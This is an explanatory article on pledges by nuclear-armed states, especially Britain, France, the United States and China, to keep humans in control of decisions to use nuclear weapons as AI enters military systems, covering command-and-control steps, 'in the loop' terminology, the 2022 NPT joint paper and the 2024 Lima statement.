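# Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use

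## What is a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons?

Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the two countries had never made this statement before.

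Neither government was proposing to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put artificial intelligence (AI) directly into its formal procedures for deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. But armed forces are adopting AI for intelligence, planning and surveillance, and a leader under missile attack has only minutes to decide, so tools that save time are attractive. A state can also alarm its rivals without automating anything. Experts at a February 2025 workshop warned that governments may assume the worst about an adversary and believe that it has connected its early-warning sensors directly to its missiles (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*,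 2025). A government that believes this has more reason to strike early in a crisis or to automate its own forces. The Lima statement was meant to ease that suspicion as well as to rule out such automation.

Seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states have made statements about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. Most of the seven use the phrase "human control", which has no agreed definition. Such statements are part of declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons, as distinct from its secret plans.

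### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications through which a state learns of an attack, decides on nuclear use, orders it and carries it out. American documents often add "communications" to the name and shorten it to NC3. Public sources describe the American system most fully, so the five steps below follow it, though other states' systems differ. Russia's system is also large and old and serves a single decision-maker, while India and Pakistan place the decision with bodies led by their prime ministers (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*).

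Under the "always/never" rule that American planners follow, a president's launch order must always get through, whatever the damage, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*).

The sequence starts with warning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes, and ground radars then track the missile. Software sorts the signals, compares them with preset thresholds and raises an alert automatically. In the American system, the software raises an alert only after two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat, according to Saltini and colleagues. Officers at command centres check the alert against other sources before deciding what to do next.

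Within moments, computers calculate each missile's trajectory, probable point of impact and arrival time, and compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is real. Human analysts check the results, but they have so little time that they rely on the software to do the calculations and flag what is urgent. If the threat still looks real, the president joins an emergency conference in which the defense secretary and the most senior military commanders describe the attack and the possible responses.

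Most of those options are prepared in advance. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of war plans. The president can pick one or, if time allows, ask US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, to prepare another. Software in the command centres already displays options and their consequences. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to go further by continuously generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence comes in.

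In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. He needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs American legislators. The president proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit" and transmits the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command. Software can compose the authenticated message to the forces, but only after a human has decided.

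Carrying out a launch order requires more people. Weapons crews verify the order for themselves before they launch, according to Brookings (2020). In the drill for the Minuteman II, a land-based missile now retired, the crew heard an alarm and a coded message, confirmed that the message was real, and unlocked a small red safe containing two launch keys, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The command-and-control expert Bruce Blair, quoted in a briefing on the Federation of American Scientists website, estimated that land-based missiles would then fire within two minutes and submarines within fifteen, and that nobody could reverse the order.

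All five steps may have to fit inside the flight time of a missile, which is about 30 minutes from Russia and perhaps half that from a submarine near the American coast. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. The United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. Erin Dumbacher, who worked on the Lima commitment while in government, points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that a president may also "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the forces that survive. But the United States keeps the option of launching on warning, and faster software will have a military use as long as it does.

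How much of this software counts as AI depends on the definition. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop counted older programs that follow rules written by engineers as AI, and by that definition the United States already uses AI to combine early-warning data. Shanahan's finding that there are no plans for direct integration can be true only of newer systems, which learn from data. Dumbacher writes that most current upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital, and that machine learning is likely only in planning, intelligence and early warning. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being introduced. Much of the evidence is secret, though, and they infer this from official statements and AI companies' partnerships with nuclear weapons laboratories.

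### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in an automated system come from American rules on autonomous weapons in general, rather than from nuclear planning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) summarises the Pentagon directive that sets out those rules. A weapon with a human in the loop can engage only targets that an operator has selected and authorised. With a human on the loop, the weapon can act by itself, but an operator watches it and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once it has been activated.

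For a nuclear launch, the difference is what happens if nobody acts. With a human in the loop, no missile launches until the president gives the order, so ten minutes of confusion would pass without a launch. With a human on the loop, the missiles launch unless somebody stops them in time, so the same delay would lead to nuclear war. With the human out of the loop, the system would launch based on its sensors' data, without anyone having a chance to object.

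Officials do not always distinguish between having humans "in the loop" and "on the loop". The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* describes Air Force and Space Force officers who want humans "in or at least on the loop", but who also insist that a machine alone will never decide on nuclear use. Having a human "on the loop" may be enough for maintenance or routing messages, but for launch decisions it would permit a system that launches weapons unless a human intervenes.

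The phrase also doesn't specify at which step the human is involved. A president can be fully in the loop when giving the order, even if software has already raised the alert, helped judge it genuine and ranked the responses. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) grants that the phrase is appealing as a simple picture of how people relate to automated processes, but argues for "meaningful human control" as the standard. However, the experts at the Federation of American Scientists workshop found little understanding of what that term comprises.

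### The forms a promise can take

Governments have made their pledges in documents that differ widely in how firmly they bind. A treaty is the strongest form. It binds its parties under international law, even after the leaders who signed it leave office, and a serious breach gives the other parties legal grounds to suspend their own obligations. No treaty covers human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy state that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

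Politically binding documents rank below treaties because governments negotiate them and endorse them by name without accepting a legal duty. The closest example is the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which includes a passage on human control of nuclear weapons. A state that endorsed the document and then ignored it would break its word, and other endorsers could say so, but they would have no legal claim.

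A joint statement, in which leaders agree on one text and publish it, is usually shorter and less detailed. In the Shenzhen declaration of 19 November 2026, Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) notes that they set no date, venue or agenda for it. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026). The penalty for breaking such a statement is embarrassment and a loss of trust.

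The Lima statement has a still weaker form. Each government published it in a readout, its own summary of the meeting, which the other side need not have approved. A government can therefore dispute a readout without going back on any signed text. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* sets the two versions side by side. Only the American one includes the leaders' call for prudence in developing military AI. But the sentence on human control appears in both in almost identical words, which makes it harder for either government to disown than most of a readout.

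The remaining forms are domestic. A government can write the pledge into its national doctrine, as the Biden administration did in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official account of American nuclear policy. Doctrine guides the officers who plan and buy equipment, but the administration that wrote it, or a later one, can change or drop it without consulting other countries. Domestic law is harder to change. The US Congress included a version of the principle in its defence act for fiscal year 2025. A president who disregarded it would have to answer to Congress and perhaps to American courts, but foreign governments could not enforce it.

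### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Several of the pledges appear in papers for meetings of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

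Members meet about every five years at a review conference to judge how well the treaty is working. There, the five recognised nuclear powers can defend their conduct to states that have given up nuclear weapons, and promising human control helps them present themselves as responsible owners. The conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so a single member can block one. The most recent conference, in spring 2026, ended without agreement even though its chair had cut the draft back to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Any government can submit a working paper or national report in its own name without the other members' consent, and Britain, France and the United States did so jointly in 2022.

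### The proposal of 2021

The idea of matching pledges became an official recommendation in the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners urged the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorise the employment of nuclear weapons (the official term for using them in war). They wanted the declaration to appear in the next Nuclear Posture Review and wanted Washington to press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states to make similar ones.

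For the United States, this meant announcing its existing policy, which required the president's explicit authorisation. The commissioners expected the benefit to come from the effect on other states. A public statement might ease rivals' fear of a surprise attack run by AI and encourage them to reciprocate. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such promises, but thought the promises could still be stabilising. States that feel confident others are not building risky automated systems have less incentive to build their own.

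The commissioners called this situation a prisoner's dilemma, but their argument fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to show restraint too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating even when it is sure the other will not. The distinction matters for a promise that nobody can check, because in an assurance game neither side gains by deceiving a partner who keeps the promise.

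The commissioners recognized that this reasoning might not apply to leaders who trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order. Such leaders might automate regardless of what their rivals did, and a political agreement would be unlikely to change their minds. The commissioners were also much less hopeful about commitments on autonomous weapons in general. They opposed a ban and predicted that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. They did not want to exclude AI from nuclear command and control altogether, and recommended it for early warning, where it might help eliminate false detections.

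### The pledges in order of date

The quotations come from the Arms Control Association; the Russian one is an unofficial translation.

- June 2022: the United Kingdom promises to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times.
- August 2022: France, the United Kingdom and the United States submit a joint paper to the NPT review conference, in which they promise "human control and involvement".
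- October 2022: the United States promises a human "in the loop" in its Nuclear Posture Review.
- September 2024: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States are among the states that endorse the Blueprint for Action.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi agree on the Lima statement.
- December 2024: a US defence act makes "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions a matter of national policy.
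- 2025: Pakistan tells the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear employment decisions.
- November 2025: China states in a white paper that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control.
- February 2026: India states that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control".
- 2026: Russia reports to the NPT review conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role".
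- May 2026: the Trump administration repeats the "in the loop" promise in its own report to the conference.

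## What did Britain, the United States and France promise in 2022?

### June: the British strategy

Britain made the first of these pledges on 15 June 2022, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The government promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". Ministers could therefore still use AI in and around the nuclear forces, as long as politicians controlled the weapons.

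The strategy is mainly a plan for modernising the armed forces, and only a small part of it concerns nuclear weapons. Quin (2022), the minister for defence procurement, told Parliament on the day of publication that the aim was to "rapidly modernise the UK's armed forces and secure our military edge". The ministry wrote the document for "all senior leaders in Defence" and gave its commands and departments six months to respond formally. Laurence Lee, the ministry's second permanent secretary, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence for Our Defence and Security* (2022) that it also wanted the attention of technology companies and launched the strategy at an industry conference, the AI Summit London.

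The pledge appears in the executive summary and again in a short passage on deterrence, which gives the reasoning. The ministry feared that AI in strategic systems could encourage "machine-speed escalation", but it also thought that better modelling and better-informed decisions could make miscalculation less likely. It promised to study how AI might amplify developments in cyber, space and nuclear technology, and added, "We strongly encourage other nuclear states to make a similar commitment." A year earlier the NSCAI had urged the United States to make a similar declaration and ask rivals to match it, but Britain did so first.

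The strategy is a policy paper without the force of law, and the ministry planned to update it after two years. It remained a statement of general policy after the government that issued it left office. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* still described the strategy and a companion paper on ethics as the UK government's "overall approach" to military AI.

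Outsiders can learn little about what "human political control" requires in practice. When a member of the House of Lords later asked about AI in nuclear command and control, the defence minister Lord Coaker replied that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. He declined to go further, citing a long-standing policy of not discussing such matters in detail, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*. His answer leaves open what software may do before the prime minister decides or after the order is given.

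### July: the joint paper

On 29 July, six weeks after the British strategy appeared, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted their *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to the NPT review conference. The conference opened in New York on 1 August, after the pandemic had delayed it four times (Wan, *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*). The three governments were therefore addressing diplomats, most of them from states without nuclear weapons, a quite different audience from that of the British strategy.

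The fifth paragraph of the three-page joint paper lists nine ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In the seventh, the three governments pledged to maintain "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions about using nuclear weapons. The paper does not mention AI. The neighbouring items concern accidents, unauthorised detonations and secure communications, so a delegate who had not followed the debate about AI could easily have read the pledge as another assurance about safe custody of the weapons.

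Much of the list describes what the three governments were already doing. They were not targeting their weapons at other states, had measures against accidental detonation, and were supporting research on how to verify disarmament. They did offer to work on secure communication channels between the capitals of the five recognised nuclear powers, and called this a "modest step".

The pledge begins with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy", and each government had grounds for saying so. American policy already required the president's explicit authorisation, French procedures already prevented any use without an order from the president, and in Britain the decision already belonged to the prime minister. None of them had to change its plans or replace any machines to sign. A new promise might also have suggested that they had previously considered something else. But these established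 rules govern the order to use nuclear weapons, while the pledge also covers actions that inform the decision, such as warning and assessment. The claim of continuity is weaker there because software had long done much of that work.

### How the three agreed the text

In the UK government's *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France on the importance* of the NPT (2022), published on 1 August, ministers said the paper set out responsible practices and showed how the three countries would carry forward the five powers' January 2022 statement on preventing nuclear war. They did not say who had drafted the paper or what the drafters had argued about.

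The best clues come from comparing the joint paper's wording with that of the US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The review came out in October, three months after the joint paper, but the American delegate Adam Scheinman told the conference's disarmament committee on 4 August that the government had completed it earlier in the year, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2022). Both documents use the phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing" and promise to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". Where the American text refers to the president, the joint paper refers to "leaders" and to "sovereign decisions".

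Overlaps that long are unlikely to be a coincidence. The simplest explanation is that American officials supplied both sentences from a review they had already finished, and the three governments then adapted them to their separate chains of command. "Sovereign" would have suited Britain and France, which both stress that their nuclear decisions are independent. The Pentagon could instead have borrowed from the three governments' text if it revised its review before publication, but this seems less likely. It is also unclear who preferred "human control and involvement" to the American "in the loop".

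The joint paper also borrows from Britain's June strategy, closely following one of its sentences in the item on dialogue between nuclear-armed states, and between them and everyone else. Officials seem to have assembled much of the list from national texts that their governments had already cleared, which would help explain how three countries with different doctrines could agree on it.

They were also used to coordinating. Senior nuclear experts from the three countries have met since 2009 in a dialogue organised by research institutes in Washington, London and Paris, and serving officials routinely take part, according to CSIS (2022), the American organiser. In their 2022 consensus statement, the experts urged the three governments to keep their messages on deterrence consistent and called for unity at NPT meetings. The statement does not mention AI, and there is no sign that the pledge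 originated in these talks.

### France

France co-signed the pledge, and its own position in 2022 rested on the authority of the president. France's *National report pursuant to actions 5, 20 and 21* (2022), submitted to the same conference, lists "political control of nuclear weapons" first among the principles of the country's deterrent. The president alone sets the alert level of the nuclear forces and decides whether to use them. "Strict procedures" ensure that no weapon can be used without a presidential order, but France discloses little about them because they are so sensitive. France deliberately leaves the circumstances of nuclear use undefined, so that an aggressor cannot calculate the risk, and it reserves the right to deliver a single nuclear warning before any larger strike. Both policies require the president to judge an adversary's intentions in a particular crisis, and both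 would be hard to write as instructions for a machine.

The French government did not mention AI in this account of its doctrine and procedures, although it updated the report in July 2022, the month of the joint paper. The Arms Control Association lists no separate French pledge from that year either. Britain also made the pledge in its strategy and the United States in its posture review, but France made it only in the joint paper. France was still interested in military AI. The British ministry had welcomed French ethical principles on the subject, and in December 2021 France had chaired the review conference of the UN convention under which states discuss autonomous weapons. French officials may have thought that reserving the decision to the president already ruled out leaving it to a machine.

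### Russia and China

The three governments presented their paper as a way of carrying out a statement that the leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers had made on 3 January 2022. The statement affirmed that nuclear war must never be fought, in words that the Shenzhen declaration later repeated. France was coordinating the five powers' regular talks at the time and had hosted a meeting in Paris the month before. In February Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces. The French government told the conference that the five had suspended their joint work as a result, though their experts could still exchange views on doctrine and on reducing risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, also reports that channels between the five powers were interrupted from early 2022.

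All five states might have negotiated a sentence on human control in this forum. With most of its work suspended, Britain, the United States and France wrote their own. In the first paragraph of their paper, they condemned Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" and its "reckless nuclear actions", and called on Russia to recommit itself to the January statement "in words and deeds".

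Russia could not have endorsed the paper without endorsing that paragraph, and its diplomats were disputing the same accusations at the conference. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 4th meeting* (2022), the Russian delegate told the disarmament committee on 12 August that Ukraine's government and its foreign backers had been the first to violate the 1994 agreement under which Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory.

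The obstacles for China were less obvious. The joint paper does not criticise China, but it combines the pledge with other commitments that Beijing had reason to avoid. The three governments called for states to suspend production of nuclear material for weapons and encouraged others to publish information about their modernisation plans. At the conference, Belgium asked China for a formal moratorium on producing this material, and Scheinman complained of China's "excessive nuclear opacity". The priority for Chinese diplomats was a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Their delegate urged all nuclear-weapon states to make one, calling it the most realistic and practical measure of disarmament. The joint paper contains no such promise, and the United States rejected one in its posture review. The Chinese delegate did not mention human control, but the session was about assurances to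 states without nuclear weapons, so his silence is weak evidence of China's view of the pledge.

The rebuke thus ruled out Russian support, and the rest of the text made Chinese support unlikely. Both governments might also have refused a more neutral text. There is some evidence that the surrounding text mattered to China, because Xi accepted a similar sentence in Lima two years later, when it came without criticism of Russia or demands for transparency. But that agreement was with Biden alone, in a different political setting.

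The three governments were probably not looking for more signatures either. They called the paper a set of "responsible practices", and their diplomats used the idea of responsibility to contrast their countries with other nuclear powers. On 12 August the French delegate argued that Russia had moved away from the responsibility that the world could expect of a nuclear-weapon state. Scheinman listed several kinds of weapon that the United States was not developing or deploying, and added that two other nuclear powers could not say the same. The three encouraged other states "to do likewise" in the joint paper's item on transparency but not in its item on human control, although in June Britain had invited other states to follow it on human control.

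### How the conference received it

The three governments offered their nine items as a starting point for measures "that the Review Conference could endorse". They then did little to publicise the item on human control. Ministers left it out of their statement of 1 August. In the disarmament committee three days later, the French and American delegates spoke about reducing nuclear risks without mentioning it.

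Most of the criticism in that session concerned risk reduction as a whole. Egypt spoke for the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that presses the nuclear powers to disarm. It supported urgent measures to reduce risk, but warned that without a direct link to disarmament they sustained "the illusion that humans could live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". The Palestinian delegate rejected the premise of the joint paper's title. She argued that it was not the conference's role to judge whether nuclear-weapon states were behaving responsibly, because the existence of the weapons was itself irresponsible. Cuba came closer to discussing AI when it complained about the automation of conventional weapons and their growing links with nuclear systems.

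These delegates objected to a bargain in which the nuclear powers would promise to look after their weapons carefully but keep them. South Africa made the same complaint about a draft from the disarmament committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review*, a bulletin by disarmament campaigners. None of the delegates objected to keeping humans in control, but a pledge to do so was at best irrelevant to governments that shared this complaint.

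The joint paper attracted attention for its treatment of nuclear threats. The three governments and their NATO allies wanted the conference to condemn threats made for coercion or blackmail, but not those meant to deter aggression, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*. But Switzerland condemned all types of nuclear threats, and Malaysia called for all of them to be rejected.

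By the last day, the conference's president had put together a compromise text, the United Nations' *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022). Its commitments for the nuclear-weapon states resemble several of the nine items. These states would have promised more dialogue, including on the implications of emerging technologies, and communication lines that could survive a crisis. They would also have continued not to target one another and tried to give leaders more time to decide. The list does not mention human control. Some delegation may have opposed it, or the three sponsors may never have pressed for it.

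The omission made no practical difference, because the conference adopted no final document. The July joint paper remained a promise by only the three states that signed it. All three of the conference's main committees had failed to reach consensus by 22 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference*. On 26 August Russia blocked the final document because of its language on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces were occupying. Britain replied that Russia could not hide from the "world's revulsion at their actions", according to the association's *UN Member State Reactions at the Close of the 2022 NPT Review*.

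The promise's reputation grew as governments and researchers became more worried about AI. The 2024 Blueprint for Action repeated the sentence almost word for word. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, described the Lima statement as an echo of the 2022 promise, and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025) put the promise first in a list of efforts to govern AI in nuclear forces. A study of the five recognised nuclear powers, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), found that all five emphasised human oversight of nuclear decisions, but its researchers could not tell how far they meant the same thing by it.

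### October: the American posture review

The Biden administration published its Nuclear Posture Review on 27 October 2022, together with the wider National Defense Strategy. The Pentagon promised that the United States would "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

The sentence met the NSCAI's request for a declaration in the posture review. Russia and China were unlikely to make matching declarations. The review notes that the United States has long experience of talks with Russia on managing crises but "has made little progress" with China. It does reaffirm the five powers' January statement, as the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* points out.

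As in the joint paper, the pledge to keep a human in the loop does not mention AI. The Pentagon presented it as one more safeguard at the end of a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised launch, where it argued that the existing system was already safe. It said that American land-based missiles were not on "hair trigger" alert and that several layers of control protected them. It added that reliable sensors would give the president time to think, and that the United States did not depend on launching under attack because enough of its forces would survive a first strike.

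Part of this argument is open to question. The Pentagon expected "time for full deliberation" in the most plausible scenarios, but some analysts estimate that the president would have ten minutes or less to decide in a surprise missile attack. The two views are compatible only if such an attack is not among those scenarios.

The Pentagon used the review to warn adversaries, reassure allies and direct its own planners. After publication, the administration was to update its guidance on using nuclear weapons, which the president approves and which shapes the war plans. The American pledge was therefore more closely tied to military planning than the joint paper was, although the published review does not indicate whether the guidance would repeat the pledge.

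Critics of the review were more concerned about the human in the loop. Drozdenko (2022) responded for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, on the day the review was published. In *Biden's Nuclear Posture Review Fails to Reduce the Nuclear Threat*, Drozdenko argued that Biden should have declared that the United States would never start a nuclear war and should have ended the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The pledge did not change that authority.

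## How did the United States and China reach their 2024 statement, and what followed?

The 2022 joint paper had three signatories, and the Biden administration soon looked for more. In a June 2023 speech, Jake Sullivan said the United States would seek a global accord to stop AI programs from ever authorising nuclear use without a human in the decision loop, the Deccan Herald reported. He also promised a new effort to bring China into arms control talks. No global accord followed, but seventeen months later Xi agreed to the single sentence of the Lima statement.

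Neither government has published a record of the negotiations. Most of the evidence comes from American officials, who had reason to present the result as an achievement. Chinese officials have explained little beyond their readouts.

### Woodside and the single round of arms control talks

In November 2023 American and Chinese officials met to discuss arms control and nonproliferation. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* that the Americans proposed advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline, and steps to avoid dangerous encounters in space. Biden and Xi met the same month at Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House announced afterwards that their teams would continue to consult on arms control and other subjects. Sullivan later said the two leaders had also agreed at Woodside to work together on AI safety and risk.

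The United States and China did not reach an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons at Woodside, Sullivan told reporters in Lima, according to the White House transcript. But American officials had probably raised the idea by then. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that the sentence in the 2024 statement took "more than a year of negotiation", so the negotiation began by mid-November 2023.

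The arms control talks ended after one round. Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee in May 2024 that China had declined a second meeting and had not responded substantively to the three proposals. The two countries still discussed nuclear weapons in other settings. Torode (2024) reported in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* that officials had resumed nuclear discussions in January as the two armed forces restored contact. Nuclear weapons were also on the agenda when the two defence ministers spoke in Singapore on 31 May, their first conversation in 18 months.

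### The public request and the Geneva talks

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the US State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western pledge. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", he said, according to Fox News, adding that Britain and France had said the same. He told reporters that a similar statement from Beijing and Moscow would be welcome "in a P5 context", meaning among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five recognised nuclear powers. The Chinese defence ministry did not immediately reply to a reporter's request for comment.

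Dean called the commitment "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior". Western diplomats had used the same idea of responsibility in 2022 to set their countries apart from Russia and China. A Chinese statement in answer to Dean would have looked like compliance with an American standard, and would have left Russia as the only one of the five without a pledge.

Dean spoke while separate contacts on AI between the United States and China were under way. On 26 April, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had agreed in Beijing to hold the two countries' first bilateral talks on AI. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. The day before, an American spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority. The official American summary of the meeting mentioned each side's approach to AI safety and American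 concern about Chinese "misuse" of AI.

Two former American officials have since described the Geneva meeting, and they disagree about its value. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, recalled in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts to outline the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about American limits on chip exports. Press reports from the time also described these complaints. Sullivan conceded that the meeting produced no significant results, but wrote that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

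McGuire and Sullivan give compatible accounts of what happened but want different things from future talks. McGuire argues that Washington should tighten export controls first because Beijing will not negotiate in good faith until it has fallen further behind. Sullivan argues for regular diplomacy at a senior level. Neither credits the Geneva meeting with producing the sentence on nuclear weapons. McGuire also calls that meeting the only such dialogue the two governments held under Biden, so the "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI that Biden and Xi later praised consisted of little more than one meeting.

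### What China resisted and what it wanted

China avoided most of what Washington proposed on nuclear weapons in this period. It declined the second round of arms control talks and did not publicly answer Dean's request. In September 2024 it also declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action, which included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons. A reporter reminded Sullivan of this in Lima. Nover (2024) described months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms.

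Sullivan gave two reasons why it was difficult to agree on even a simple statement. Chinese officials, he wrote, are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral agreement with Washington would have shown a difference between Beijing and Moscow. China was strengthening its ties with Russia at the time, and two days after the Geneva talks, Putin and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to deepen their countries' partnership.

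McGuire traces the scepticism to Chinese military thinking. Leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to the Americans contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he believes gave American and Soviet leaders a sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe. China also had a practical reason to avoid talks that might turn to the size of arsenals. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China would increase its operational warheads from 500 to 1,000 by 2030.

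China made its own proposal in February 2024, urging the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty in which each would promise never to use nuclear weapons first against the others. Jenkins told the senators that she knew of a specific Chinese proposal, but that several American agencies would have to consider it together. She also questioned how such a policy fitted with China's rapid build-up. The United States had already rejected a no-first-use promise in its 2022 posture review.

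A no-first-use promise limits when a state may use nuclear weapons, while a promise of human control concerns who or what makes the decision. A state could keep either promise and break the other. China could therefore accept the American sentence without abandoning its own proposal, but it would give Washington something it wanted and get no progress on no-first-use in return.

In July 2024 China broke off the talks on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). By the American account, China had already refused for months to schedule another meeting, so the announcement mainly gave a public reason for an existing refusal.

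The two governments still agreed on the sentence on human control after the break, probably because they were discussing it in another channel. Sullivan and Wang Yi had been meeting regularly, and in August 2024 Sullivan travelled to Beijing, where he also met Xi. Chinese officials call these contacts "strategic communication". In Lima the two presidents praised the contacts' "important role", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). It is not publicly known at which meeting the two sides settled the wording. A reporter in Lima said Sullivan had obviously negotiated the sentence in advance and asked him whether the Chinese position had changed. Sullivan replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and that there was one now.

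### Why Xi agreed in Biden's last weeks

Biden and Xi met in Lima eleven days after Donald Trump won the American presidential election and about two months before Biden left office. When reporters asked why Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan replied, "You'd have to go to them on it." Chinese officials have not given a reason, so any explanation must be inferred from the circumstances.

One explanation for China's agreement is that the promise required it to give up very little. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. McGuire calls nuclear use "likely a class of one", because he can think of no other military capability in which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. But this doesn't explain why China agreed in November 2024, since it would have given up just as little at Woodside a year earlier, or that September,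 when other states endorsed the Blueprint for Action.

China's nuclear doctrine gives it reasons both for and against automating launch decisions. A government that plans only to retaliate has no reason to rush a first strike, so it has less use for a system that saves minutes. But it must be able to retaliate even after an attack has killed its leaders, and an automatic system is one way to guarantee that. Xi gave up this option in Lima, at least in words.

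The Chinese-language readout, which Han and Yang reported for the state news agency Xinhua, offers a better clue. It puts the words on nuclear weapons at the end of a long sentence about AI governance, after the leaders' dialogue on the subject, their support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations, and international cooperation. Beijing had suspended talks with Washington about reducing nuclear risks, but it was still willing to talk about AI. By treating human control as a matter of AI governance, it could accept the sentence without reopening the nuclear talks.

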